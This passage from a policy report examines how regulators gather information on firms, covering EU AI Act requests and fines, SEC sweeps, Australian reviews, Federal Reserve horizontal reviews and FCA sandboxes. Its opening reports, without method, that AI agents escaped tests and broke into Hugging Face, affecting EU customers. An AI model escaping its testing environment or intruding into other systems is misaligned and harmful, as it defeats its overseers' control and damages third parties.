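The Commission may also have to defend its right to request this information. Article 91 lets it request information needed to assess compliance with the AI Act, but the Act exempts research, testing and development. The break-ins happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

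An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission likens the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Even if the Commission is right, its argument covers only models that escape. Officials studying internal deployment would also want to know about other tests, including those where an agent tried to escape and failed, but the Commission's reading may not let it demand that information. A company could still answer voluntarily. If it refuses, the Commission may learn about unsafe practices only after they have harmed someone else.

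### How long the answers take

On 6 December, nearly fifteen weeks after the first requests, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open later that month. The EU had sent its questions quickly, but a round of answers and at least one follow-up took most of the autumn.

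The time needed to read the answers may be part of the problem. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. If each of 30 replies took one specialist four weeks to read, compare and query, the work would occupy all 40 people full-time for three weeks, and they also have other duties, including the dialogues with providers. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers the Office badly short of staff for its mandate and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain to expand the team that supervises general-purpose AI to at least 160 people by 2030.

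Christoph suggested in May that the Office could begin by asking every company that had signed the Code of Practice how it was meeting its commitments, which would have given a baseline for later comparisons. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, signatories receive more trust, while other providers should expect more requests and supply more detail. This rewards companies for signing, but it also means the Commission collects less comparable information about the signatories.

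In the United States, the FTC has sent study orders to social media and video companies under section 6(b). For the AI incidents, it used civil investigative demands, which are compulsory and issued as part of an investigation. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 to obtain documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Two weeks earlier, the FTC had confirmed that it was looking into possible harm to consumers from several AI companies.

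Companies probably produce documents sooner under an investigative demand because they know the agency may bring a case, but for the same reason their answers will probably be guarded. A study order would better show what is normal in the industry, especially if it also went to companies that had not had an incident.

### Refusals and incomplete answers

Some companies may withhold information even from officials in their offices. Commission officials inspected the online marketplace Temu in Ireland without notice from 2 to 5 December 2025, under a law on foreign subsidies. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents about its EU operations, IT systems and specific business records.

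Because the requests came up during an inspection, the case is only a rough guide to mailed questionnaires. It does show how long a dispute over access can take. The Commission's preliminary view became public at the end of July 2026, almost eight months after the inspection, and it concerned only whether Temu had cooperated, not whether foreign subsidies had distorted the market.

If a company ignores an AI Act request, the Commission can send a second one, and Euractiv reports that the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either. Misleading answers are harder to catch, so the law has to keep companies at risk of consequences for longer. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

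The largest possible fine for a false answer is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the official text of *Article 101* published by the European Commission. The same limit covers failing to comply with an Article 91 request and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million, which probably comes from Article 99 of the Act. That limit applies to false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems (European Union, 2024). A provider that misleads a national authority could thus face a much smaller fine than one that misleads the Commission.

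To fine a company, the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. When it sets the fine, it has to consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### When a false answer pays

A company that cares only about money will answer honestly if the expected fine is larger than what it would gain by lying. If G is the gain, F the fine, and p the chance that the regulator discovers the lie and imposes the fine, the condition is

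p × F > G.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, and an honest answer about its testing would force it to delay a product at a cost of €9 million. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million. If the company expects the maximum fine, lying would cost it more than it saves on average when the chance of being fined is above 9/60, or 15%. The company might reasonably expect a smaller fine, which would raise that threshold.

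| Fine the company expects | Chance of a fine above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| €60 million (the 3% maximum) | 15% |
| €20 million (1% of turnover) | 45% |
| €15 million (a quarter of the maximum) | 60% |
| €6 million (a tenth of the maximum) | None, since the fine is below the gain |

The maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for small companies. Below a turnover of €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the fixed amount becomes the limit. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, that limit is 15% of a year's revenue.

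Regulators can raise the chance of detecting a lie more easily than they can change the law on fines. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for businesses that build products on a provider's model. If each channel independently had a 10% chance of exposing a particular lie, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. In the example, a 19% chance would deter a company that expected the maximum fine, but not one that expected a fine of €20 million.

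Officials can also include a few questions whose answers they already know, for example from a former employee or a business customer. A company that cannot tell which questions these are has to treat every answer as one officials might check. This works less well once companies learn that the regulator has few such sources.

The simple condition leaves out some consequences of lying. A company caught lying once will probably face closer questioning for years. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose an honest answer would lead the Commission to order a model off the EU market. Discovery of a lie would bring the same order, so lying gains the company only the revenue from the months in between, even if the model earns far more in the EU than any possible fine. The sooner the regulator reads the answers and follows up, the smaller that revenue is.

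Many wrong answers are careless rather than dishonest. Article 101 covers negligence, so companies have a reason to check their work. In the same invented example, suppose that a proper internal check costs €300,000 and cuts the chance of a €60 million fine for a careless error from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is €600,000, twice the cost of the check.

Fines do not close a gap in understanding, and they may do harm if they push staff to guess a number rather than admit they don't know. Officials should therefore accept "not known" as a proper answer and ask what it would take to find out. If nine of the twelve developers do not know how many of their employees can use an untested model, learning this is probably more useful to someone writing a rule than receiving nine confident estimates.

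## Sweep examinations and horizontal reviews

Officials can send examiners to companies to check what the companies have written. Examiners learn little about an industry from one company, so officials studying a new technology usually examine several companies on the same topic.

A sweep, which consists of short visits to many firms, is the better choice when officials do not yet know what normal practice looks like. Once they know what to measure, they can use a horizontal review, which examines similar firms using the same scope, to find those that have fallen behind.

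### A sweep, step by step

In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) swept the US securities industry to learn how firms protected themselves against cyberattacks. It went through roughly these steps:

1. The SEC chose a topic and listened to the industry, holding a public roundtable on cybersecurity on 26 March 2014.
2. Its examiners wrote their requests. On 15 April they published a seven-page appendix of 28 sample requests, according to Morgan Lewis' *Five Takeaways About Cybersecurity from the OCIE Cybersecurity Initiative*.
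3. They decided how many firms to visit. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) reported a plan to examine more than 50, out of about 4,500 broker-dealers (firms that trade securities) and over 10,000 investment advisers.
4. They interviewed key staff and reviewed documents. By the end they had done this at 57 broker-dealers and 49 advisers, as Proskauer's *SEC Releases Results of Cybersecurity Examination Sweep* recounts.
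5. They published a summary of what they had found on 3 February 2015.

Examiners normally write privately to each firm about the problems they found there, and the firm has to reply. The public summary comes later and describes the industry without naming anyone.

The exercise took nearly ten months from the published list to the summary. Examiners found that 88% of the broker-dealers and 74% of the advisers had experienced cyberattacks, directly or through a supplier, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster discusses SEC Report on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Cybersecurity* (2015). The vast majority had written security policies, but many had gaps in their protection.

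Gibson Dunn thought the planned sample small, and even the 106 firms eventually examined were less than 1% of the industry. But the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of firms in it, and hardly at all on the size of the industry. If the SEC had picked its firms at random, the true share of broker-dealers attacked would probably have been between 77% and 94%, and of advisers between 60% and 84%. Those ranges are narrow enough to show that attacks were common, but they overlap, so the sweep is weak evidence that attacks were more common among broker-dealers. If examiners chose the firms by hand, the ranges could be wrong in either direction.

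The figures also count only the attacks that firms noticed. A firm with poor monitoring could honestly report none.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, published a 46-page report on the same day. Vedder Price's *SEC and FINRA Issue Results of Cybersecurity Examinations* explains that FINRA drew on its own targeted examinations in 2014 and a 2011 survey, and described practices it considered effective. FINRA's report was probably more useful to a broker wanting to improve its security, while officials deciding whether the industry needed a rule would have wanted the SEC's percentages. But some brokers may have had to respond to both sets of examiners in the same year.

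### What the SEC asked about AI

The SEC was much less open about its 2023 sweep on AI. It sent several investment advisers requests covering 26 broad topics, as McNamee, in *SEC probes AI use by investment advisors*, reported from a Wall Street Journal story. A spokesperson would not confirm or deny that the sweep was taking place, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Exam Sweep Probes Investment Advisers’ Use of AI* (2024), so outsiders know about it mainly from letters that circulated in the industry. The longest list of the requests is in Mintz's *The US Securities & Exchange Commission Targets AI on Multiple Fronts*. Examiners asked advisers for, among other things:

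- a description of their AI models and techniques, and the sources of their data;
- internal reports of any incident in which AI had raised regulatory, ethical or legal issues;
- written compliance procedures, security measures, and contingency plans in case an AI system failed;
- sample reports on how they had validated the algorithms that give automated advice, and how well those algorithms performed;
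- a list of committees with AI duties, their members, how often they met and whether they kept minutes;
- every client disclosure or marketing document that mentioned their use of AI, including audio and video.

Because the examiners asked for both the models and the advertisements, they could compare what an adviser told its clients with what it did. The requests covered much more than conflicts of interest, the subject of a predictive data analytics rule that the SEC had proposed that July and later withdrew.

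When examiners request incident reports, an adviser that records every problem will send a thicker file than one that records nothing. If examiners treat a thick file as a bad sign, they punish the firm with better habits, and other firms will learn to write less down. Examiners could reduce this problem by first asking how the firm decides what to record, then reading the file with that in mind.

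Mintz expected the SEC to use the answers for guidance, enforcement, or both, since sweeps can come before enforcement cases. An adviser that received the letter could not tell which use the SEC intended, whereas in 2014 the SEC had announced its purpose.

### The Australian review of AI

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services and consumer credit, examined fewer firms in more detail than a typical sweep does, but did not need the firms to be alike. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) describes how its staff asked 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice to list every use of AI that affected consumers as of December 2023. The firms listed 624. Staff read detailed information on every use at firms with few, and on a selection at firms with many. They also collected policies and strategy documents, and met 12 of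 the firms in June 2024 to ask for context.

ASIC found that firms used AI fairly cautiously, mostly to help people make decisions and seldom in direct contact with customers. Only 12 of the 23 firms had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and only 10 had policies that mentioned telling customers about their use of AI. At two firms, the arrangements for managing AI had fallen behind its use.

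One of the most useful findings came from an internal document at a lender that was using a bought-in AI model to predict which customers would default. About ten months after the model went live, a report to a senior committee described it as a "black box" and admitted that staff had built it with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform. The lender used the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. In a survey, the lender might have ticked "partial understanding", and officials would not have learned that it was using the model to help decide who got credit.

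ASIC acknowledges that its sample did not represent the industry, because it chose firms that it thought most likely to be using AI. Even so, two of the 23 reported no relevant uses, and 11 reported fewer than six. Although ASIC licenses these firms and had its own intelligence about them, it misjudged several, so a regulator with no licensing records would probably do worse.

The total of 624 is also rough. Some large firms put several uses on one line of the form, and ASIC counted each line as one use unless the firm confirmed the number. Three firms each reported more than 100 uses, so they account for at least 303 of the total, and if one of them had read the form differently, the total could have changed considerably.

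The data were ten months old when ASIC published them in October 2024. The delay mattered little for the older statistical techniques behind most of the 624 uses, but it did matter for generative AI. Firms were running 22 generative uses with known launch dates, 18 of them from 2023, and were developing another 26. If half of those in development went live before publication, the number in operation would have risen by about 60%.

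The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of the largest ones in late 2025. In April 2026 it sent its findings to every firm it regulates (APRA (2026)). All of the large firms were using AI, and some depended heavily on a single supplier. Boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations, and many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI. ASIC has also planned a follow-up review of banks' AI and its effects on customers, which will concentrate on emerging uses, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*.

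### A horizontal review, step by step

The US Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, has made heavy use of horizontal reviews. Officials carrying one out would normally go through these steps:

1. They choose one issue, and a group of firms similar enough to compare.
2. They fix the scope, with the same questions, definitions and dates for everyone. If firms have to calculate something, they all start from the same assumptions.
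3. One team examines all the firms at about the same time. An examiner might read the same part of every firm's file, so that one person judges all of them by the same standard.
4. The team sets the results side by side and asks the outliers to explain themselves.
5. Each firm receives a letter with its findings and a deadline for fixing them. The Federal Reserve calls its findings "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if they are urgent.
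6. The firm makes the changes and sends evidence, and officials close the finding once they are satisfied.
7. Officials tell the firms how they compare with one another, and may publish some of the results.

Of the twelve invented AI developers described earlier, three finish their cyberattack tests before staff can use a model. Officials might measure how many days staff at each developer used its latest model before the tests finished, and get 0, 0, 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 45 and 90. The median is 6.5 days. If officials questioned only the 45-day developer, it might explain convincingly that thorough tests take time. But its delay is about seven times the median, so officials who had all twelve figures would want to know what its tests involve that the others' do not. The developer may run far better tests, in which case it is the firm officials most want to learn from.

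### The 2009 stress test

The best evidence that officials can compare firms quickly comes from the financial crisis. In late February 2009, three US agencies began examining the country's 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time, to find out how much capital each needed to survive a recession worse than forecasters expected. They published the results on 7 May, about ten weeks later, according to Bernanke (2009, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*), then chair of the Federal Reserve. The 19 companies held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system (Bernanke 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*).

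The agencies reported each bank's results under the same "more adverse" scenario, as the Federal Reserve (2009) had announced the day before. According to newspaper headlines collected by the blog beSpacific, the banks could lose up to $599 billion. Ten banks had to raise capital to cover a total shortfall of $75 billion.

Several features made this speed possible. The agencies wanted one number from each bank, the size of its capital shortfall. Banks already kept detailed loan records and reported them under common accounting rules. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part, about eight for each bank. The government also knew how it would use each answer, because the Treasury had a programme ready to provide capital to banks as a bridge to private investment.

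Officials studying a new technology will seldom have all of these. There is no agreed unit for measuring how well a company controls its AI, so officials would have to define one before making the first comparison. Staffing is a harder limit. If all 150 specialists had worked full-time for ten weeks, each bank would have taken about 79 person-weeks. At that rate, the 40 people working on AI safety at the EU's AI Office could review five developers in ten weeks, provided they did nothing else.

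A fast review can still be inaccurate. Nobody can check a forecast of losses in an imagined recession unless that recession happens. The comparison between banks was probably more reliable than the loss totals, because an error in the scenario affected all 19 banks, though not equally.

Publishing each firm's result puts pressure on the weak ones, but it can also hurt them. A bank named as short of capital could lose its depositors, though the Treasury's programme reduced that danger. If a regulator named the AI developer with the weakest security, thieves would know which one to target. Officials would do better to tell each developer privately where it ranks.

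### The Federal Reserve cuts back

Until recently, the Federal Reserve put nearly all of its large and foreign banks through horizontal reviews with a uniform scope, covering capital, liquidity and other risks. This group consists of US banks with at least $100 billion in assets, except the eight largest and most complex, and foreign banks with at least $100 billion in assets in the United States. It had 33 members at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

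On 29 October 2025, the acting heads of the supervision division told staff to stop doing horizontal reviews of large banks, including the top eight, unless the deputy director decided that the benefits of a particular review outweighed its costs (Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). Examiners who carry one out must measure each bank against supervisory expectations, not against the best bank in the group. They must also tell the banks confidentially how they compare.

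The memo became public three weeks later. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said it would "sharpen" the agency's focus on material financial risks (Fortune, 2025). The memo's themes match those of a proposal that two other federal bank regulators made the same month (Simpson Thacher, 2025). An update in April 2026 kept the limits on horizontal reviews (Guynn and Williams, 2026, in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*).

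In 2026 the Federal Reserve moved to smaller reviews of banks grouped by size, complexity, business model and risk. It no longer includes every large bank automatically, and it may ask different questions of different banks in the same review. If another regulator has already examined a bank on the topic, the Federal Reserve will rely on that work as far as it can, and may leave the bank out. It expects these changes to let it give banks their results sooner.

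Under the new test for starting a review, the deputy director weighs benefits to the safety of the banks under review or to the stability of the financial system. The test does not list learning how a new technology works across the industry, so as to write a better rule, as a benefit. Officials could argue that good rules make the system more stable, but that benefit is distant and hard to measure, while the costs are immediate.

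The threshold for findings has risen too. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention only if a bank has broken a law, has already suffered significant harm, or has a problem that would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to its financial condition. A badly documented AI model would seldom meet that standard before it caused large losses, though examiners can still record it as a non-binding observation.

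### Slow follow-up and layered sign-off

The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who audits the agency, has since published evidence against the old system. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026), published in July, examines 15 findings that supervisors made at 13 large banks. Six of the findings came from horizontal reviews. Supervisors took several months to close five of these after the bank sent evidence of its fix, and about six weeks to close the sixth.

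The main cause was that supervisors often did not finish checking a bank's fix until the next annual horizontal review. Three groups also had to coordinate before anyone could close a finding: the bank's supervisory team, the leaders of the horizontal review, and an oversight group that made the final decision. Interviewees told the evaluators that these layers could cause delays.

The sample can't show that horizontal reviews are slower than other examinations. It is small, the evaluators picked it by judgement, and it includes only nine findings from examinations of single banks. Six of those nine were still open, and the evaluators saw no pattern in the three that supervisors had closed. However, several staff told the evaluators that delays in checking horizontal findings were common.

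The delays were also a fault in the follow-up, not in the comparison. Supervisors already knew in the first year which banks were outliers. They could have kept the annual review and checked each fix when it arrived, with one named person able to close routine findings. Oversight by a central group stops one bank's supervisory team from accepting a fix that another team would reject, but the group could do that by checking a sample of closed findings afterwards.

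The Federal Reserve has instead chosen to rely on a bank's own internal auditors to confirm that a fix has worked, provided supervisors have judged those auditors effective. This will save time on familiar problems but looks much weaker for AI, where the Australian regulator found that many audit teams lacked the necessary skills. One Federal Reserve official gave a rough benchmark of reviewing the quality of a bank's auditors every three years, and the inspector general's evaluators suggested doing so more often.

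### Firms that know the test

Firms change their behaviour when they know what examiners will ask, which is partly why the SEC published its cybersecurity requests in advance. Cahlamer and Irgens explain in *Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE) Cybersecurity Initiative* that the SEC wanted to give compliance staff "questions and tools" they could use themselves. This probably improved security at firms that no examiner visited, but it also made the sweep a worse measure of how secure firms had been before the SEC published its requests.

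Suppose a share p of firms have a written policy before the announcement, and a share q of the others write one before the examiners arrive. The examiners then find that the share with a policy is

p + (1 − p) × q.

If 40% of firms had a policy before a sweep was announced and three-quarters of the rest then wrote one, examiners would find policies at 85% of firms (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75). They might conclude that the industry needs no rule, although the sweep prompted more than half of those policies. Examiners could identify the original 40% by asking each firm for proof of when it first adopted its policy. They can also ask for things that a firm cannot produce quickly, such as a year of committee minutes or logs from an old test.

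Secrecy is of limited help in a sweep. The SEC never confirmed its AI sweep, but copies of its letters circulated among law firms, and Mintz advised all advisers and broker-dealers to check their procedures against the letters. Surprise probably lasts only a few weeks, so officials who want to measure existing practice should send all their requests on the same day.

Repeated reviews are easier to game than single ones. In the 2009 stress test, banks had about ten weeks and no earlier test to learn from. If supervisors used the same scenario every year, banks could buy assets that do well in it, and their results would improve while their risks stayed the same. Supervisors can change the scenario each time, though this makes results harder to compare between years. They could also keep one part fixed and vary the rest.

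### When best practice becomes an unwritten rule

When examiners compare firms, they can create rules that nobody has formally adopted. Suppose examiners visit five banks and find that four review their AI models monthly and the fifth does so quarterly. No regulation sets a frequency, but the examiners tell the fifth bank that it is behind its peers, and it moves to monthly reviews. The next year one bank begins weekly reviews, and the other four start to look slow. After a few rounds, the banks may be doing a lot of work that no one has shown to be worth the cost and that nobody had a chance to comment on.

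Federal Reserve examiners may identify best practices but may not criticise a bank for failing to adopt them. This seems right as long as officials have a written standard to measure against. With a new technology they often have none, because they are running the review to find out what the standard should be. In that case, officials can report the range of practice without criticising the slowest firms, and propose a rule for anything they want to require, with evidence of its cost.

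The Australian prudential regulator's letter shows how hard it is to separate these steps. The regulator examined a group of large firms, then wrote to all regulated firms with lists of what it "expects", including continuous monitoring of AI systems. It described the letter as guidance based on its current observations and said it might consider new policy later. It also warned that it would take stronger action against firms that did not manage AI risks adequately for their size and complexity. A small insurer would probably treat the lists as requirements, although they are based on what officials saw at much larger firms.

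Sharing the results can make the problem better or worse. A bank that learns how its practices compare with those of other banks can judge whether a different practice makes sense. But the Federal Reserve gives its comparisons only to the banks that took part, so other banks, legislators and the public cannot learn from them or object to the standard they imply. The SEC and ASIC avoided this by publishing summaries that named no firm.

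### Burden

Examinations take firms' time, and regulators can easily underestimate how much. In its AI letters, the SEC asked advisers for a list of every medium they used for marketing, from podcasts to pitch books, with two recent examples of each kind of advertisement. A large firm might need several people for several days to answer that one request.

ASIC has promised to send 15% fewer notices for its thematic reviews (Martin, 2026, *ASIC tightens AI watch, speeds up licensing*). It is also working with the prudential regulator so that firms do not have to supply the same data twice. But the target counts notices, and firms' workload depends more on how long each notice is. If ASIC replaced 100 notices of 20 questions with 85 notices of 30, it would meet the target but ask 2,550 questions instead of 2,000. A better measure would be the hours firms spend answering, which US agencies already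 have to estimate under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

A regulator can save work by relying on another regulator's examinations, but the two may have asked different questions. If one agency examined how a bank tests its AI models and another examined how a different bank chooses suppliers, their files can't be used to compare the two banks on either practice. Agencies that want to share the work need to agree on common questions before anyone visits a firm.

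### What officials lose by comparing only a few firms

Suppose that 3 of the 33 large banks in the Federal Reserve's group share a serious flaw in how they use AI, and supervisors review 8 banks at random. The sample would include none of the three 42% of the time and all three about 1% of the time. A review of all 33 would include all three, though examiners might still overlook the flaw.

The Federal Reserve gives larger and riskier banks more attention instead of choosing banks at random. This improves its odds of finding problems if it judges risk well, which it probably does for loans and deposits after decades of data. With a new technology, officials are still learning which firms carry the most risk. When ASIC picked the firms it thought most likely to be using AI, it found that about half of them barely used it.

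Grouping similar firms together can also hide a weakness they all share. Suppose the four smallest of the twelve developers are those with delays of 10, 12, 45 and 90 days. The median of that group is 28.5 days, so the developer at 45 no longer looks unusual, and officials might even praise the one at 10 days for its speed, although 10 days is longer than the median for all twelve.

The Federal Reserve tailors its reviews because comparing small firms with large ones can be unfair. A small developer may have fewer staff to run tests, or a less dangerous model. But officials drafting a rule for both need to know whether small firms are slow for good reasons or because nobody has ever compared them with faster firms.

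If the group examined and the questions differ every year, officials also cannot tell whether practice has improved or whether a new rule has had any effect.

A regulator could cheaply avoid most of these losses by separating the common questions from the detailed ones. Every year, it might ask all 33 banks the same five factual questions, such as how many AI models they use and when each was last independently tested. It would then send examiners to eight banks, some chosen for their unusual answers and a few at random. The random visits matter because a bank with a serious problem can still give five ordinary answers.

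## Sandboxes, pilots and protected submissions

Written requests and examinations mostly show officials what firms already do. To see a product before it reaches the whole market, officials can offer firms something in return, such as a temporary exemption, advice on how the law applies, or a promise not to use the information against them. Firms decide whether to accept, so officials learn mainly about firms that want what is on offer.

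The FCA opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016. Over fifty countries have introduced sandboxes for finance, according to Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, cites a 2023 estimate of about 100 sandboxes across all fields, including self-driving vehicles and legal services.

### How a sandbox test runs

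The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) and the current timetable in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* give roughly these steps:

1. The firm applies. It has to show that it does or supports financial business in the UK, that its product is genuinely new and could benefit consumers, that it needs the sandbox to test the product, and that it is ready to start.
2. FCA staff check eligibility within two to three weeks. A panel of senior officials then aims to decide within another 8 to 12 weeks, and firms cannot appeal.
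3. The FCA and the firm agree on a legal tool. In the first year the options were an authorisation restricted to the test, a waiver of a rule, guidance on how the rules apply to the firm, or a letter promising no enforcement action.
4. The firm and its FCA case officer write a test plan. The plan caps the volume of business and sets safeguards, such as extra capital. Every firm also needs an exit plan, so that it can close the test at any point with little harm to customers.
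5. The firm runs the test with real customers. The first groups of firms had six months.
6. The firm gives the FCA a final report on the results and what it will do next.

If a test lasts six months, officials wait eight to ten months from application to result, not counting preparation time. The SEC's whole cybersecurity sweep of 106 firms took about as long.

Some safeguards also produce information. Several firms tested software that gives financial advice. In one test, an experienced adviser sat in and could correct the software's recommendation before the customer received it. If an adviser corrected 30 of 200 recommendations, officials would have an error rate of 15% and 30 examples to read, and the 30 customers would not have received the bad advice.

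### What the FCA learned in its first year

The FCA supported 50 of the 146 firms that applied to its first two groups, and by October 2017, 41 of them had run tests or were running them. Seventeen firms used distributed ledgers, the shared record-keeping technology behind digital currencies, so officials could compare several uses of one technology. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. Every transfer took less than an hour and cost 5% to 50% less than the best alternative. The FCA also saw what limited such services, including swings in the currency's value and a shortage of exchanges. It often required the firms to guarantee full refunds of any money lost in transit.

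The sandbox's most useful findings for rule-writers were probably about the obstacles firms faced. Banks refused to open accounts for a number of sandbox firms. These looked to the FCA like blanket refusals, and individual banks seemed to apply their own criteria inconsistently. The FCA already knew from research that banks were dropping some kinds of customer, but a bank was unlikely to report its own inconsistency in a questionnaire. The FCA also found that many firms wanting to underwrite insurance could not meet its entry requirements even for a small test. It had the power to address some of these obstacles.

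The FCA judged its sandbox mostly by what happened to the firms. Three-quarters of the first group finished testing, about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment. The FCA said it would use what it learned in policymaking and supervision, but it did not name any rule it had changed, though one year is a short time to change a rule.

### Who gets in

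The FCA (2026) released its application figures in reply to a freedom of information request. The percentages below follow from them.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 (2016–17) | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| Groups 3 to 5 (2017–19) | 229 | 76 | 33% |
| Groups 6 and 7 (2020–21) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| After group 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
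| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The later shares are probably too low, because the FCA now takes applications year-round and counts a firm as accepted only when it starts testing. The figures also include five more acceptances for the first two groups than the FCA reported in 2017. Even so, the sandbox has accepted only a little over 200 applications in ten years.

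The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, published in April 2026, covers the sandbox and Innovation Pathways, a service that gives firms early advice on how the rules apply to them. In 2025, 87% of applicants were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. In the UK survey of AI, a few heavy users account for most of the use, so an official who knew only the sandbox would have a poor idea of where most AI is used.

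### What a capped test can miss

Limits on customers protect the public, but they also hide uncommon problems. If a product harms a fraction h of its customers, and n customers take part in the test, the chance that the test includes at least one harmed customer is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Customers in the test | Harm to 1 in 100 | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
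| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A test with 500 customers will more often than not miss a harm that affects one customer in a thousand. If the firm later sells the product to two million people, that harm would affect about 2,000 of them. Officials can state in advance the smallest rate of harm that would change their decision and set the cap on customers high enough to detect it, or they can accept that the test won't show whether the product causes such a rare harm.

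Time limits have a similar effect. A six-month test can show whether customers understand a savings app, but not whether an AI lender's customers will still be repaying their loans in three years.

### The FCA's AI schemes

The FCA now runs two schemes specifically for AI. One, the Supercharged Sandbox, provides data sets, computing power and software to firms still developing an idea. For the first group, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, 132 firms applied. The FCA accepted 22 according to its *Supercharged Sandbox* and 23 according to its *Theme 4*. A second group has 21 organisations, according to Open Banking Expo.

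AI Live Testing is for firms that are almost ready to launch. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) lists three phases: discovery, validation of the framework, and testing of the AI system. Firms get support from Advai, a British company that specialises in AI testing. Seven firms joined the first group in October 2025. In April, the FCA (2026) named eight firms in the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their trials include payments made by AI agents, credit score advice and the detection of money laundering. The insurer and pension provider Scottish Widows is in both groups, so the scheme covers 14 firms.

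These firms are much larger than most sandbox applicants, which partly corrects the bias towards start-ups. The FCA (2025) planned for five to ten firms in each group and said it might accept more, depending partly on how well they represented the sector. But fourteen volunteers, each testing something different, cannot show what is normal across the sector.

The FCA hopes to learn how to translate broad principles into safe results for consumers, and where firms struggle to interpret its rules. Applications opened in July 2025, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Before then, on 19 October 2026, it published examples of good and poor practice that drew partly on both AI schemes. They cover the treatment of consumers, governance and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carried an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.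 A committee of MPs had asked for guidance by the end of the year.

Most of what the FCA knows about bad practice must still come from outside its two AI schemes. Lawyers warned in October that the FCA was ready to act on AI failings it had detected at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. The schemes had admitted fewer than 60 firms, so most of those companies must have been outside them.

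### Money raised by sandbox firms

Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche studied whether Britain's sandbox helped the firms in it. Because firms entered in groups at different times, the economists could more easily separate the effect of the sandbox from a general boom in investment. Firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. A firm that would otherwise have had a 20% chance, for example, would have a 30% chance. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

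This is good evidence that the sandbox helped participants, but it does not measure what the FCA learned. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox may have reduced the information gap between firms and investors, though they do not rule out that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. Under either explanation, the firms would have raised the money even if the FCA had ignored their final reports. As Allen notes, Cornelli and colleagues also caution that their results do not settle whether sandboxes benefit society overall, since running them often takes public money and consumers' interests matter too.

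If investors treat admission to a sandbox as approval, firms outside it may find it harder to raise money. However, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of positive externalities, meaning benefits that spread beyond the participating firms. This evidence concerns benefits to the industry rather than to the regulator.

Officials could measure their own learning with fairly little effort. Before each test, they would write down what they wanted to know, their best guess at the answer, and the decision that depended on it. Afterwards, they would count the wrong guesses and the changed decisions. A sandbox that changed no decisions in five years would be a poor research tool, though it might still support new companies well.

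### Allen's criticisms

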